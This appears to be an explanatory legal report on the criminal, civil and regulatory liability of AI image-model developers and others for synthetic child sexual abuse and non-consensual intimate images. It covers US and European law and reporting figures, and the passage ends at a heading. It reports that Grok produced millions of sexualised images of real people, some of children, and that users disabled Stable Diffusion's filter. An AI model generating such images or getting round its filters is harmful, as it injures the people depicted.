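# Legal liability of AI developers for synthetic sexual abuse images made with their models

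## How synthetic abuse images arise and who supplies the tools

Image and video generators are AI models that turn a written request, or a photograph plus a request, into a new picture or clip. Some people have used them to make child sexual abuse material (CSAM, called child pornography in older statutes) and sexual pictures of adults without their consent. The person who typed the request is the obvious suspect, but a company trained the model, and often someone other than the user ran it. A stranger may also have adapted the model, a website may have distributed it, and an app may have added a simple menu. Which of them is legally liable for the image depends on what it shows, what each of them knew and could have prevented, and the country.

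The same image can lead to criminal, civil and regulatory liability at once. Under criminal liability, the state prosecutes someone for an offence and can imprison or fine them. Under civil liability, a person who has suffered harm can sue whoever caused it for money or for an order to stop. Under regulatory liability, a public authority can fine or issue orders to a business that breaks its statutory duties, even if no victim comes forward.

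State of mind matters most in criminal cases. Someone acts with intent when they aim at a result, and with knowledge when they are aware of what they are doing or what will follow from it. Negligence is a failure to take the care a reasonable person would have taken, and it requires neither intent nor knowledge. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) explains that German law punishes intentional acts by default and negligent ones only where a statute expressly says so. The paper gives the example of a programmer whose image editor someone else later uses to make illegal pictures. It is usually hard to prove that the programmer intended this. The paper also distinguishes the perpetrator, who commits the offence, from the participant, who encourages or assists it. A model's supplier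 will normally be a participant, if either. A supplier who could not be convicted may still lose a civil lawsuit, because civil claims can often succeed on negligence alone.

### Kinds of image

People disagree most about the harm of fully synthetic images, which depict no real, identifiable child. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, argue that such images may make abuse seem normal, may draw people with a sexual interest in children into offending, and complicate police efforts to find out whether a child in a picture needs rescue. The point about police is the strongest because it follows from the images' realism alone. The other two, which Ó Ciardha and colleagues describe as risks, rest largely on theories of offending, position papers and literature older than today's generators.

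When someone alters a real child's likeness to make a sexual image, the victim is clearly that child. American cases call the result a morphed image. One common form is nudification, which uses AI to turn a picture of a clothed person into a nude or sexual one. The people who do this include children's classmates and extortionists who have never met them. One survey that Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite found that one in ten minors knew of peers who had used generative AI to make explicit images of other children. Among reports of financial sexual extortion with identifiable tactics, 11 percent involved threats with fabricated images.

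Some models are trained on abuse material, which adds victims whom the finished picture may not show. Offenders train existing models on large collections of abuse images, or on one child's likeness, and sell the results, according to the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). It cites a web page with links to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named abuse victims. Whether or not a picture from a model trained on abuse images resembles one of the children in them, somebody used the record of those children's abuse to build the model.

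The same tools produce intimate images of adults, and the harm again falls on the person depicted. The central legal issue for adults is whether the person consented, which is not an issue for CSAM because a child cannot consent to sexual activity.

### From dataset to user

The first suppliers are those who compile the training data, often billions of captioned pictures from the open web. One such collection, LAION-5B, held about five billion and turned out to include links to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Dataset compilers can check their collections against lists of known abuse images, but they have no contact with the eventual users and little control over what others build with the data.

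The developer, which trains and first releases a model, has the most influence over what the model can do. It selects the data, tests the model, adds safeguards and decides whether outsiders may download the files. Even if the developer removes abuse images from the data, the model may still produce them by combining what it has learned separately about children and about adult pornography, as Ó Ciardha and colleagues warn. Because researchers have published that risk, a developer accused of negligence will find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen it. A developer cannot know who is requesting what unless it also runs the model for the public.

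A fine-tuner trains an existing model further on examples they choose. Artists do this to get a consistent style. Because fine-tuners choose the examples, it is harder for them than for anyone else who supplies the user's tools to deny knowing what the new version is for.

Fine-tuners then upload their models to hosts, such as Hugging Face and Civitai. A host can read a model's title, description and tags, look at the sample pictures and take the model down, but it cannot see what people do with the files on their own computers. Scale is also a difficulty. Civitai reported that in 2024 users trained 446,000 small add-on models and downloaded 600 million images and videos through its site. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) maps this supply chain and describes developers and hosts as its bottlenecks, because a few of them supply many apps and users. It also reports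 that people download modified models, modify them again and re-upload them, so several fine-tuners may have contributed to the model behind a single abuse image.

A deployer runs a model as a service or an app. The deployer can see the requests, the uploaded photographs and the results, and it can refuse requests, suspend users and alert the police. Some deployers are accused of wanting people to use their services for abuse. An August 2026 overview by the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) describes a complaint in a federal court in New Jersey, which alleges that the company behind ClothOff, a nudification app, offered it to everyone on the internet with no safeguards against making CSAM. The user is the last party in the chain and knows what they asked for.

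### Hosted and open-weight models

A hosted model stays on the provider's servers, and users can access it only through those servers. An open-weight model is a set of files that anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement. Kamachee and colleagues compare two 2022 releases that illustrate the difference.

OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April 2022 as a hosted model. The company filtered sexual content out of the training data and had outsiders test whether the model could be made to produce harmful content. It also screened requests and results, required registration, suspended suspicious users and kept updating the system as problems appeared. Researchers still got some sexual content past the screens, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 at scale to make intimate images of particular people.

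Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 1.0 four months later with open weights. It too had a licence, a user agreement and a filter for sexual content. But users could run the model on their own machines and switch the filter off, and Stability AI could not enforce its terms of use because it could not see what they did. Derivatives of the model became effective tools for making intimate images without consent.

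This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of openness, because the two models also differed in their training data. OpenAI had filtered its data, while Stability AI had trained on a weakly curated collection with a good deal of pornography in it. Openness does explain why nobody could fix the problem afterwards. A provider that discovers a weakness in a hosted model can fix it for every user the same day. Once people have copied an open-weight model, as Ó Ciardha and colleagues put it, "there is no central authority capable of restricting its use". The old version keeps working even if the developer publishes a safer one.

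US law obliges online providers to report suspected child sexual abuse material (CSAM) when they become aware of it. The National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) points out that this depends on providers finding the material on their own servers. They cannot detect an image being generated on a user's laptop.

An open-weight developer has to act against misuse before release. Careful filtering of the training data can make a model more resistant to later tampering, though determined users can still undo some of that resistance. Kamachee and colleagues conclude that developers who skip the filtering, add too few safeguards and then publish the weights "foreseeably contribute" to harm they could have reduced. Foreseeability is central to negligence law, but this conclusion is the judgment of researchers, most of them computer scientists, and courts apply their own tests.

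### Figures on scale

In 2025, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that searches for abuse material and has it removed, assessed 3,443 AI-generated videos as showing photorealistic child sexual abuse, up from 13 in 2024. They made up about 5 percent of the criminal videos the IWF assessed that year, based on totals in its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*. Analysts placed 65 percent of the AI-generated videos in the most serious category under UK law, compared with 43 percent of the other criminal videos.

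IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports 4,586 realistic still images in 2025. Viewers could not tell these images from photographs, so UK law treats them as photographs. In the first six months of 2026, the IWF assessed another 6,310 AI images that met the legal definition, roughly 40 percent more than in all of 2025, according to bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). These figures include only images that analysts found, so they can rise because analysts search more or because abuse increases, and they exclude images that never leave a private computer.

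A separate British figure is a closer measure of altered images of real children. In the first half of 2026, Report Remove, a service for under-18s who want sexual images of themselves taken offline, received 420 reports of images that the children believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* cautions that some of them may have been made with ordinary editing software.

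American figures are far bigger and easier to misread. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, the national channel for reports of child sexual exploitation, which logged 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. The 2025 jump is not a reliable measure of growth in synthetic images, because Amazon's AI division filed 1.1 million of that year's reports after scanning training data for its models. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, highlighted Amazon's explanation that the 380,000 reports it filed in the first half of 2025 flagged known images of real victims and that none concerned AI-generated material.

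NCMEC breaks down the remainder in *Generative AI (GAI)*, its page on the subject:

| CyberTipline reports in 2025, without Amazon's | Number |
|---|---|
| CSAM that companies found in training data | 12,000+ |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made CSAM | 7,000+ |
| Users attempting to generate it with an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000+ |
| Users engaging with or altering a CSAM file through AI, with no text prompt | 145,000+ |
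| Other uses of AI in child exploitation, such as chat | 3,000+ |
| Some link to AI, but too little information to tell what | 133,000+ |

NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts more than 182,000 reports of people "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" AI-made CSAM. That number is the sum of the second, third and fourth rows, and about four fifths of it comes from the fourth, which covers users who put an existing abuse file into an AI tool. Only some 7,000 reports clearly concern a user who made or held a synthetic image. The true number is surely higher, because another 133,000 reports are unclear and almost none of the reports cover models that people run at home. NCMEC's staff have also labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated since 2023, while the companies that submitted the files flagged just over 11,000. By the end of 2025, NCMEC knew of more than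 275 identified victims.

### The Grok episode

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. Users can ask Grok's public account on X to alter a picture. In late December 2025, large numbers of users began asking it to undress women and children in real photographs, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually, and Grok posted the results publicly. Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, *The New York Times*, 2026).

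The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, which calculated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, some 23,000 of them depicting children. CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok produced in that period and sorted them with the help of an AI tool. Its table, which The Decoder reproduced in *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, lists 12,995 sexualised images in the sample, 101 of them of likely children. CCDH scaled up these counts to get its totals. The estimate for children is less certain because it is based on only 101 images. Chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and that range doesn't account for mistakes by the AI tool.

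"Sexualised" is also a much broader category than "illegal". CCDH included images of anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing. It did not look at the requests, so its estimate does not separate edited photographs of real people from wholly invented images, as Engadget noted in *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Many of the images may have broken some country's law, but nobody has established how many, and NAAG goes beyond the evidence when it describes all 23,000 images of children as CSAM.

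Other counts broadly support this. In their own analysis, Conger and colleagues conservatively estimated 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The European non-profit AI Forensics had already examined more than 20,000 Grok images by 5 January. In *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), it found that 53 percent showed people in minimal attire and 2 percent showed people who looked 18 or younger, though some of the images in the 2 percent were not sexual.

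xAI changed the tool in steps. On 8 January it limited image generation by Grok's X account to paying users, which a spokesperson for the British prime minister said merely turned the feature into "a premium service". On 14 January X announced that the account would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing for anybody, paying or not, as DW reported. It also promised to block the generation of such images of real people on X, but only in places where they are illegal. The next day Gizmodo could still get Grok's separate website to undress a picture of Musk with a free account, and a week later the website and app still let users make sexual content in private.

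xAI controlled most of the supply chain in this case, since it developed the model, deployed it and hosted its output through X. Users sent their requests to an account xAI controlled, so it could hardly say that it had no means of seeing them. TechSpot reported X's public position that anyone who prompts Grok for illegal content will face the same consequences as someone who uploads it, which puts the responsibility on the user. Authorities in several countries, including Britain, India and Malaysia, still opened investigations, 35 American attorneys general wrote to xAI to demand better safeguards, and people depicted in the images went to court.

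## When a generated image is illegal in the United States

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from abridging freedom of speech, and pictures count as speech, even vile ones. A legislature that wants to ban a kind of picture therefore generally has to fit it into one of the few categories the Supreme Court leaves unprotected. The two that matter for generated images are obscenity and pornography made with real children. A fully synthetic image has no real child in it, so obscenity is the only secure ground for punishing anyone over it.

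### Harm to a real child

The rule for images of real children comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *New York v. Ferber* (1982). Ferber ran a Manhattan bookshop and sold an undercover police officer two films of young boys performing sexual acts. According to FindLaw's copy of the opinion, a jury acquitted him of promoting an obscene performance but convicted him under a related law that did not require proof of obscenity. New York's highest court overturned the conviction, partly because the law could also apply to medical and educational books. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling and upheld the law.

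In New York v. Ferber, the Supreme Court held that a state may ban films of child sexual abuse whether or not they are obscene. The Court reasoned that protecting children from sexual exploitation is an interest of the highest importance. It found that the films are a permanent record of abuse, that each new viewer adds to the child's injury, and that selling the films gives producers a motive to abuse more children. It also considered any artistic or scientific value in the films to be tiny.

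Eight years later, in *Osborne v. Ohio*, the Court extended this to possession at home. Police had found four sexually explicit photographs of adolescents in the defendant's house. The Court held that Ohio could punish him because the state was trying to destroy a market that exploits children, not to control his thoughts. It added that the pictures record the victim's abuse and that abusers use such pictures to seduce other children. Except for the point about seduction, this reasoning depends on a real child having been photographed. The seduction point came up again in the argument over computer-made images.

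### Obscenity and the private home

The test for obscenity comes from *Miller v. California* (1973) and has three parts, all of which the prosecution must prove:

- The average person, applying the standards of the community, would find that the work as a whole appeals to the prurient interest, meaning a shameful or unhealthy interest in sex.
- The work shows sexual conduct that the law specifically defines, and shows it in a patently offensive way.
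- The work as a whole lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

The test doesn't depend on how someone made the picture, so a drawing or a generated image can be obscene just as a photograph can. The apparent age of the people shown probably affects whether a picture counts as offensive. A realistic picture of a young child in a sexual act would likely be found obscene, while a picture of what looks like a 17-year-old might not be. But a jury has to decide on each work, and juries in different places may decide differently.

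A state also may not punish someone merely for having obscene material in the privacy of his own home. The Supreme Court set this limit in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), when it reversed a man's conviction for possessing three reels of obscene film that police had found while searching his home. The Court held that states otherwise retain broad power to regulate obscenity.

Later decisions kept this right very narrow. It does not cover buying or selling obscene material, importing it even for private use, or carrying it across state lines. For decades, people could lawfully keep such material at home but had no lawful way to get it. An image generator on a laptop changes that, because the user can make the picture at home, the only place where *Stanley* applies, without needing a seller.

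### Free Speech Coalition and the 1996 ban

Congress anticipated computer-made images in the Child Pornography Prevention Act of 1996, which extended the federal ban from images of real children to any sexually explicit picture that "appears to be" of a minor. The Act also covered material promoted in a way that "conveys the impression" of showing a minor. An adult-entertainment trade association sued, along with the publisher of a book on nudism, a painter of nudes and an erotic photographer. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, struck down both provisions, while four other appeals courts upheld the Act in separate cases.

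In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court agreed with the Ninth Circuit. The Act did not follow the *Miller* test, since it ignored community standards and artistic value. Read literally, it covered a Renaissance painting of a mythological scene, or a film of *Romeo and Juliet* with adult actors who look young. One explicit scene could expose the owner of an acclaimed film to severe punishment without anyone considering the film's merits.

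The government argued instead that *Ferber* permitted the ban, because the images were nearly indistinguishable from the ones that case allowed states to prohibit. The Court answered that *Ferber* was based on how child pornography is made, not on what it looks like. Virtual images, the Court said, record "no crime" and create "no victims" by their production. *Ferber* had even suggested using a young-looking adult or a simulation where a work needed such a scene, so it made little sense to cite the decision in support of banning those alternatives.

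That left four arguments about indirect harm, which FindLaw's text of the opinion sets out. Prosecutors still use all four, so they matter more than what happened to a repealed definition.

**Grooming.** Abusers might show the images to children to persuade them to take part in sex. The Court did not deny this, but it pointed out that cartoons, video games and candy can serve the same purpose, and that the state can punish adults who misuse them. The state cannot ban speech that adults are entitled to see just because it might reach children.

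The government argued that the images whet the appetites of paedophiles and encourage them to offend. The Court replied that a tendency to encourage crime is not enough to ban speech, and that the government had shown only a remote connection between the images and abuse. It indicated that a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" might have justified a ban, so new evidence could change the outcome.

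**The market for real images.** The government argued that people trade virtual and real images together, so ending the trade in real images requires banning both. The Court found this "somewhat implausible". If the two were interchangeable, it reasoned, the legal images would drive out the illegal ones, since few producers would risk prison by abusing a child when a computer could make the images instead. This reasoning assumes that virtual images compete with real ones. AI has made that assumption shakier, because some offenders train models on real abuse images or put such images through AI tools. Those offenders use real images to make new ones, so cheaper generation could increase demand for real images.

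**Proving that a child is real.** If experts can't tell a photograph from a computer image, defendants who hold photographs of real abuse may go free. The Court said that banning lawful speech to catch unlawful speech "turns the First Amendment upside down". As a compromise, the government proposed reading the Act to require the accused to prove that the image was lawful. The Court doubted that this was constitutional, and found the Act's defence too narrow anyway because it did not cover people charged with possession or anyone who had made an image by computer without using actors.

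Justice Thomas voted with the majority but wrote separately that the proof problem was the government's best argument. He rejected it only because the government could not name one defendant who had been acquitted by claiming that his images were computer-generated. He warned that technology might evolve until the government could no longer prove that children in pornographic images were real. In that case, he would let Congress restrict virtual images if the law was narrow or contained a suitable defence. Three other Justices would have upheld the ban on computer-made images immediately, though one of them, Justice O'Connor, would have limited it to images virtually indistinguishable from pictures of real children.

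### What Congress did in 2003

Congress responded within a year with the PROTECT Act. It rewrote the definition of child pornography and added a separate obscenity offence that prosecutors could use if the courts rejected the new definition.

The definition is in section 2256(8) of title 18 of the U.S. Code, the collection of federal statutes, and it has three categories:

- Category A covers images whose production involves "the use of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct".
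- Category B covers computer images that are, or are "indistinguishable from", images of a minor engaging in such conduct.
- Category C covers images that someone has "created, adapted, or modified" so that an identifiable minor appears to be engaging in it.

Under the official definitions on GovInfo, a picture is "indistinguishable" if an ordinary viewer would conclude that it shows an actual minor. The term excludes drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings. An identifiable minor is a real person recognisable by their face or another distinctive feature, though prosecutors don't have to prove the child's identity.

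All three categories require "sexually explicit conduct", which covers intercourse, bestiality, masturbation, sadistic or masochistic abuse, and the lascivious exhibition of the genitals or pubic area. Simple nudity isn't on the list, and neither is a child in a bikini, which is why most of the Grok pictures of children would be hard to prosecute as CSAM. Such pictures could still qualify, because a note in the U.S. Code's *Certain activities relating to material constituting or containing child pornography* records Congress's view that an exhibition can be lascivious even when the child is clothed.

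Category B is constitutionally the weakest of the three. It is narrower than the 1996 wording and close to what O'Connor had proposed, but the Congressional Research Service's *Child Pornography* points out that it still bans some images that are not obscene. *Free Speech Coalition* seems to forbid such a ban. Congress tried to save the category by widening the defence that the Court had found too narrow. A defendant can now avoid conviction, including for possession, by proving that nobody used an actual minor to produce the image. For a fully synthetic image, this is easier for the person who generated it than for someone who downloaded it from a stranger. The defence does not apply to Category C.

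Under that defence, it is unclear whether training a model on photographs of real abuse counts as using an actual minor to produce the new picture. Congress wrote the statute with cameras and image editors in mind.

*Obscene visual representations of the sexual abuse of children*, section 1466A of the U.S. Code, creates a separate obscenity offence. It covers pictures of any kind, expressly including cartoons and computer-generated images, and the minor need not exist. Subsection (a) punishes anyone who knowingly produces, distributes or receives such a picture, or possesses it with intent to distribute. A first offence carries five to twenty years in prison. Subsection (b) punishes simple possession with up to ten years, or up to twenty if the picture shows a young child, and sets no minimum sentence. People charged with possession have a defence if they had fewer than three pictures and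 promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police.

Each subsection covers obscene pictures and, in a separate clause, graphic pictures of certain sexual acts if the pictures lack serious value. The second clause is more open to constitutional challenge because it uses only one of *Miller*'s three parts. A federal trial court in Iowa held it unconstitutional in *United States v. Handley* (2008), but a federal appeals court upheld it against a similar challenge in *United States v. Dean* (2011). Prosecutors can avoid this challenge by charging the image as obscene.

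Federal offences usually need some link to commerce between states, but under section 1466A that link can be very slight. Making the picture with materials that had crossed state lines, including by computer, is enough. A laptop shipped from another state would qualify, and so would a model downloaded from the internet.

The PROTECT Act also replaced the "conveys the impression" provision with an offence of offering or requesting child pornography. The Supreme Court upheld this offence in *United States v. Williams* (2008) because proposals to engage in illegal transactions have no First Amendment protection. The offence depends on what the speaker believes, or wants others to believe, about the material. Someone who advertises synthetic images as photographs of real abuse therefore commits it, even if no real photographs exist. So does someone who offers obscene images of minors, whether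 or not the minors are real. But *Williams* left *Free Speech Coalition* intact, so people may still offer synthetic images that are not obscene if they describe them honestly.

### Altered images of real children

*Free Speech Coalition* did not decide whether the ban on altered images is constitutional, because nobody in the case had challenged it. The Court remarked only that such images "implicate the interests of real children" and are in that sense closer to those in *Ferber*. Lower courts have had to work out the question themselves, mostly in cases where someone had pasted a child's face onto an adult's body.

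Courts have nearly always ruled against people who made or kept sexual images altered to show a real, recognisable child. In *United States v. Hotaling* (2011), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states, upheld the conviction of a man who had put girls' faces on the bodies of naked women. The Sixth Circuit reached a similar result in *Doe v. Boland* (2012), a civil suit against a lawyer who had altered stock photographs of two children to use as courtroom exhibits. The Fifth Circuit followed in *United States v. Mecham* (2020), the case of a man who had kept pornographic images with his grandchildren's faces on them. Each court gave much the same reasoning. No one abused the child to make the picture, but the child is recognisable in it and suffers reputational and emotional harm.

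The Eighth Circuit reached the same result by different reasoning in *United States v. Anderson* (2014). It doubted that an image of adults with a child's face added belonged in the *Ferber* category, since no child had taken part in a sexual act. It therefore applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, which requires a compelling government interest and a law narrowly tailored to it, but still upheld the conviction. The clearest contrary ruling is *State v. Zidel* (2008), in which New Hampshire's highest court held that the state could not punish mere possession of such composites, because making them had not harmed the children and the defendant had not shown them to anyone.

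The Supreme Court has not settled the matter, but under most legal authority, altered images are the most clearly illegal of the images that AI produces without a new act of abuse. Image generators should do little to change this, because Category C covers images "created" to show an identifiable minor, whether the software copied a photograph or drew the face from scratch. Category C will be harder to apply to a face that blends several children or resembles a real child by accident.

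### United States v. Anderegg

On 25 August 2026, the Seventh Circuit decided *United States v. Anderegg* (2026), the first federal appeals ruling to apply these rules to a modern image generator used at home. The ruling binds federal courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. The case has not gone to trial, so the facts are still allegations.

In October 2023, Meta reported that an Instagram user had sent a minor what looked like AI-generated CSAM in a direct message. In the same conversation, the user had said he made the images with Stable Diffusion. Investigators traced the account to Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin software engineer, and searched his home. The government says he had installed Stable Diffusion on his laptop with added components and used it to make hundreds of realistic sexual images of young children. The Independent, citing court papers, reported more than 13,000 AI-generated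 images, only some of which showed abuse.

Prosecutors charged Anderegg under section 1466A with producing obscene images of minors, distributing them, transferring them to a child under sixteen, and possessing them. They conceded that the images do not depict an actual child and that nobody can link the images to one, so they could not rely on *Ferber* or *Osborne*. Anderegg asked the trial judge to dismiss the charges, but the judge dismissed only the possession count. The government appealed that dismissal, so the possession count was the only one before the appeals court.

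The government first argued that *Stanley* didn't apply because Anderegg had used interstate commerce, since his computer had crossed state lines and he had downloaded the model from the internet. The court rejected this argument. It agreed with the trial judge that the film reels in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too, according to Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), which reprints the whole opinion. The link to commerce gives Congress the power to legislate, but it isn't the wrong that the statute punishes. Prosecutors had also admitted that they would base the possession count solely on what Anderegg had at home. The government also argued that *Stanley* protects only obscene material showing adults. The court found no such limit, because *Stanley* depended on where the material was, not on what it showed.

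The remaining question was whether some stronger interest could override the right. The government argued that virtual images are used for grooming, normalise abuse, support the market for real images and make it difficult to prove that a child is real. The court rejected these arguments because the Supreme Court had already done so in 2002. It noted that prosecutors had been invited to show a stronger connection between virtual images and abuse but had not done so. They had repeated the old claims, in places almost word for word.

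The judges looked at some of the research and found it inconclusive. The US Sentencing Commission reported in 2021 that 43.9 percent of offenders sentenced for possessing child pornography had engaged in aggravating conduct before or alongside the offence. It had concluded in 2012 that, according to most of the research, viewing such material does not cause people to commit sex offences without other risk factors. The two findings are compatible, since people who already abuse children may also collect images. Neither concerns synthetic images in particular, and a government that wanted to use the opening left in 2002 would need studies of those images.

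All three judges joined the ruling but openly expressed misgivings. Judges Lee and Kolar added a concurrence asking the Supreme Court for guidance. They quoted Thomas's warning and suggested that what he foresaw may now be happening. Their evidence is only partly relevant. They cited NCMEC and others on how synthetic images burden investigators and make it harder to identify real victims, which is a serious problem, but Thomas was worried about prosecutions failing because nobody could prove that a child was real. Neither the opinion nor the concurrence names a case in which that has happened.

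Researchers have found hundreds of CSAM images in a major dataset for training image generators. The concurring judges reasoned, on a point the government never raised, that if AI models can learn from real abuse material, a market for synthetic images might increase demand for real ones, and the concerns behind *Osborne* would return. In 2002 the Court could assume that virtual images had nothing to do with real abuse, but that assumption may not hold for images from a model trained partly on photographs of it.

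The argument would need much more development to win a case. The images in that dataset were collected from the open web along with billions of others, and nobody had asked for them, so it is not obvious that collecting them created any demand. The argument applies much better when a fine-tuner deliberately collects abuse images to train a specialised model. Even then, prosecutors would have to show what the particular model the defendant used was trained on, and perhaps that he knew. The record in *Anderegg* contained no such evidence, and the two judges said that it was insufficient to evaluate the issue.

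Lyons (2026), in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, argued that the Supreme Court could not have imagined AI-generated CSAM at scale in 2002 and that its reasoning deserves another look. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, called on the Court to clarify the law. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *7th Circuit affirms First Amendment bars criminal count* (2026) predicted that the case would probably reach the Court. No petition for rehearing or Supreme Court review was publicly known by early December 2026. The normal 90-day deadline for asking the Supreme Court to hear the case passed on 23 November, but a Justice can extend it by up to 60 days.

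### What the ruling leaves illegal

*Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM*, by the child-protection group PACT, accurately describes the Seventh Circuit's ruling as being about possession within the home. The ruling changes very little outside the home. In *United States v. Whorley* (2008), another appeals court had upheld a man's conviction under section 1466A for receiving obscene cartoons of children on a computer in a public employment office. The Seventh Circuit distinguished that decision without criticising it, because receiving material over the internet differs from possessing it at home.

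Even at home, the right to possess obscene material may give less protection than it seems to, because anyone who generates an image has also produced it, and production is a separate offence with a five-year minimum sentence. Anderegg had claimed a right to produce obscene material at home as well as to possess it, but the trial judge let the production count stand and the appeals court did not review that decision. The defence could fairly argue that a right to keep an image means little if making it at home is a serious crime. But *Stanley* protects only possession, and courts later refused to extend it to obtaining obscene material. If a higher court extended *Stanley* to private production, that would affect AI far more than the ruling on possession.

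The table covers federal law. States have their own statutes, some written specifically for AI, but the same constitutional limits apply.

| Type of image | Production | Distribution | Possession at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of a real child's sexual abuse, including an AI-edited copy | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal (*Osborne*) |
| Altered image making an identifiable child appear to engage in sexually explicit conduct | Illegal if meant for distribution; keeping the result is illegal anyway | Illegal | Illegal under the statute; federal appeals courts have upheld convictions, but the Supreme Court has not ruled |
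| Fully synthetic and obscene | Illegal under section 1466A; the charge against Anderegg stands | Illegal | Protected in the Seventh Circuit; *Stanley* supports the same result elsewhere |
| Fully synthetic, realistic, not obscene | Probably protected (*Free Speech Coalition*) | Banned by Category B, but probably protected | Banned by Category B, but probably protected |
| Fully synthetic, plainly a drawing or cartoon, not obscene | Protected | Protected | Protected |

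Sexual images of adults are not CSAM, however realistic they are, and most are not obscene. But the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a federal crime to publish an intimate image of an identifiable adult without consent, including one made with AI. The Act also prohibits threats to publish such an image, but not making one and keeping it private.

For a developer, the main lesson of *Anderegg* is that a user's right to keep an image does not make it lawful to produce or distribute one. *Stanley* protects a person in a private home, and that protection does not extend to a company's servers. When a hosted model returns an obscene image of a child, the image travels over the internet from the provider to the user. That looks much more like the distribution and receipt punished under section 1466A than like private possession at home. The offence requires someone to act knowingly, and a provider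 would contest the case on that element.

An open-weight developer is less directly involved in making the image. But under current law, a user who generates an obscene image on a laptop at home still commits the production offence, so prosecutors could accuse the developer of assisting a crime.

A developer also cannot design safeguards around the boundary of obscenity. A filter can estimate whether a picture shows a child in a sexual act, but it cannot determine what a jury in a particular town would find patently offensive, or whether a face belongs to a real child. A company that allows the lawful images has to guess at both for each image. It can avoid this guesswork by refusing to generate any sexual image of an apparent minor. The First Amendment does not prevent such a policy, because it restrains the government and not private companies.

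## What other countries prohibit and how far their laws reach

American courts look mainly for harm to a real child, while many other democracies judge the image by its appearance, and some also ban drawings that nobody could mistake for a photograph. People in all of these countries can use the same model, so its developer can't consider only one country's rules.

The table compares the law on a fully synthetic sexual image of a child that an adult makes and keeps at home.

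| Country | Realistic image | Obvious drawing or cartoon |
|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Illegal if indecent | Illegal if pornographic, obscene and of a listed kind |
| Germany | Illegal if the child appears to be under 14 | Legal |
| Canada | Illegal, but an exception may cover material a person makes alone and keeps private | Same |
| Australia | Illegal if reasonable people would find it offensive | Same |
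| Japan | Legal | Legal |

### The United Kingdom

The *Protection of Children Act 1978* makes it a crime in England and Wales to take or make an indecent photograph of a child. In 1994 Parliament added "pseudo-photographs", which are images, made by computer or otherwise, that appear to be photographs. A pseudo-photograph counts as showing a child if that is the main impression it gives, even if some of the physical features are an adult's. Prosecutors therefore never have to prove that a real child exists, which was the problem that worried Justice Thomas in 2002. The maximum sentence for making a pseudo-photograph is ten years.

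*Indecent and Prohibited Images of Children*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors, tests AI images by whether they would look like photographs if printed. The guidance also shows that English courts read the word "make" broadly. Opening an email attachment or downloading a picture can count, so generating one easily qualifies. Juries decide whether the image is indecent and whether it shows a child, without expert evidence on age. A picture can be indecent without showing any sexual act, so British law covers some images that fall outside the American definition of sexually explicit conduct.

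Images that don't look like photographs come under the *Coroners and Justice Act 2009*, which applies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland and expressly covers imaginary children. It bans possession of a "prohibited image", which must meet three conditions. The image must be pornographic, meaning evidently made mainly for sexual arousal. It must focus on a child's genitals or anal region, or portray one of the sexual acts on a statutory list. It must also be grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene. The maximum sentence is three years. Films with an official age classification are exempt, but clips extracted from them for sexual arousal are not.

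### Germany

Section 184b of the German Criminal Code covers sexual material about children under 14, and section 184c covers those aged 14 to 17. Under section 184b, possession is a crime if the material reproduces an actual or realistic event. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues explain that "realistic" includes lifelike pictures that are not photographically accurate. Section 184c punishes possession only if the event was real. Possessing a realistic synthetic picture of an apparent 16-year-old is therefore not an offence in Germany, but it can lead to prison in England.

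Artistic images, such as drawings and animations, are legal to make and keep in Germany as long as the person doesn't intend to disseminate them. Disseminating them is a crime, though the range of sentences is lower than for realistic material. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues warn developers against assuming that a model limited to cartoons is safe, because a developer usually can't tell which users plan to publish what they make.

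### Canada, Australia and Japan

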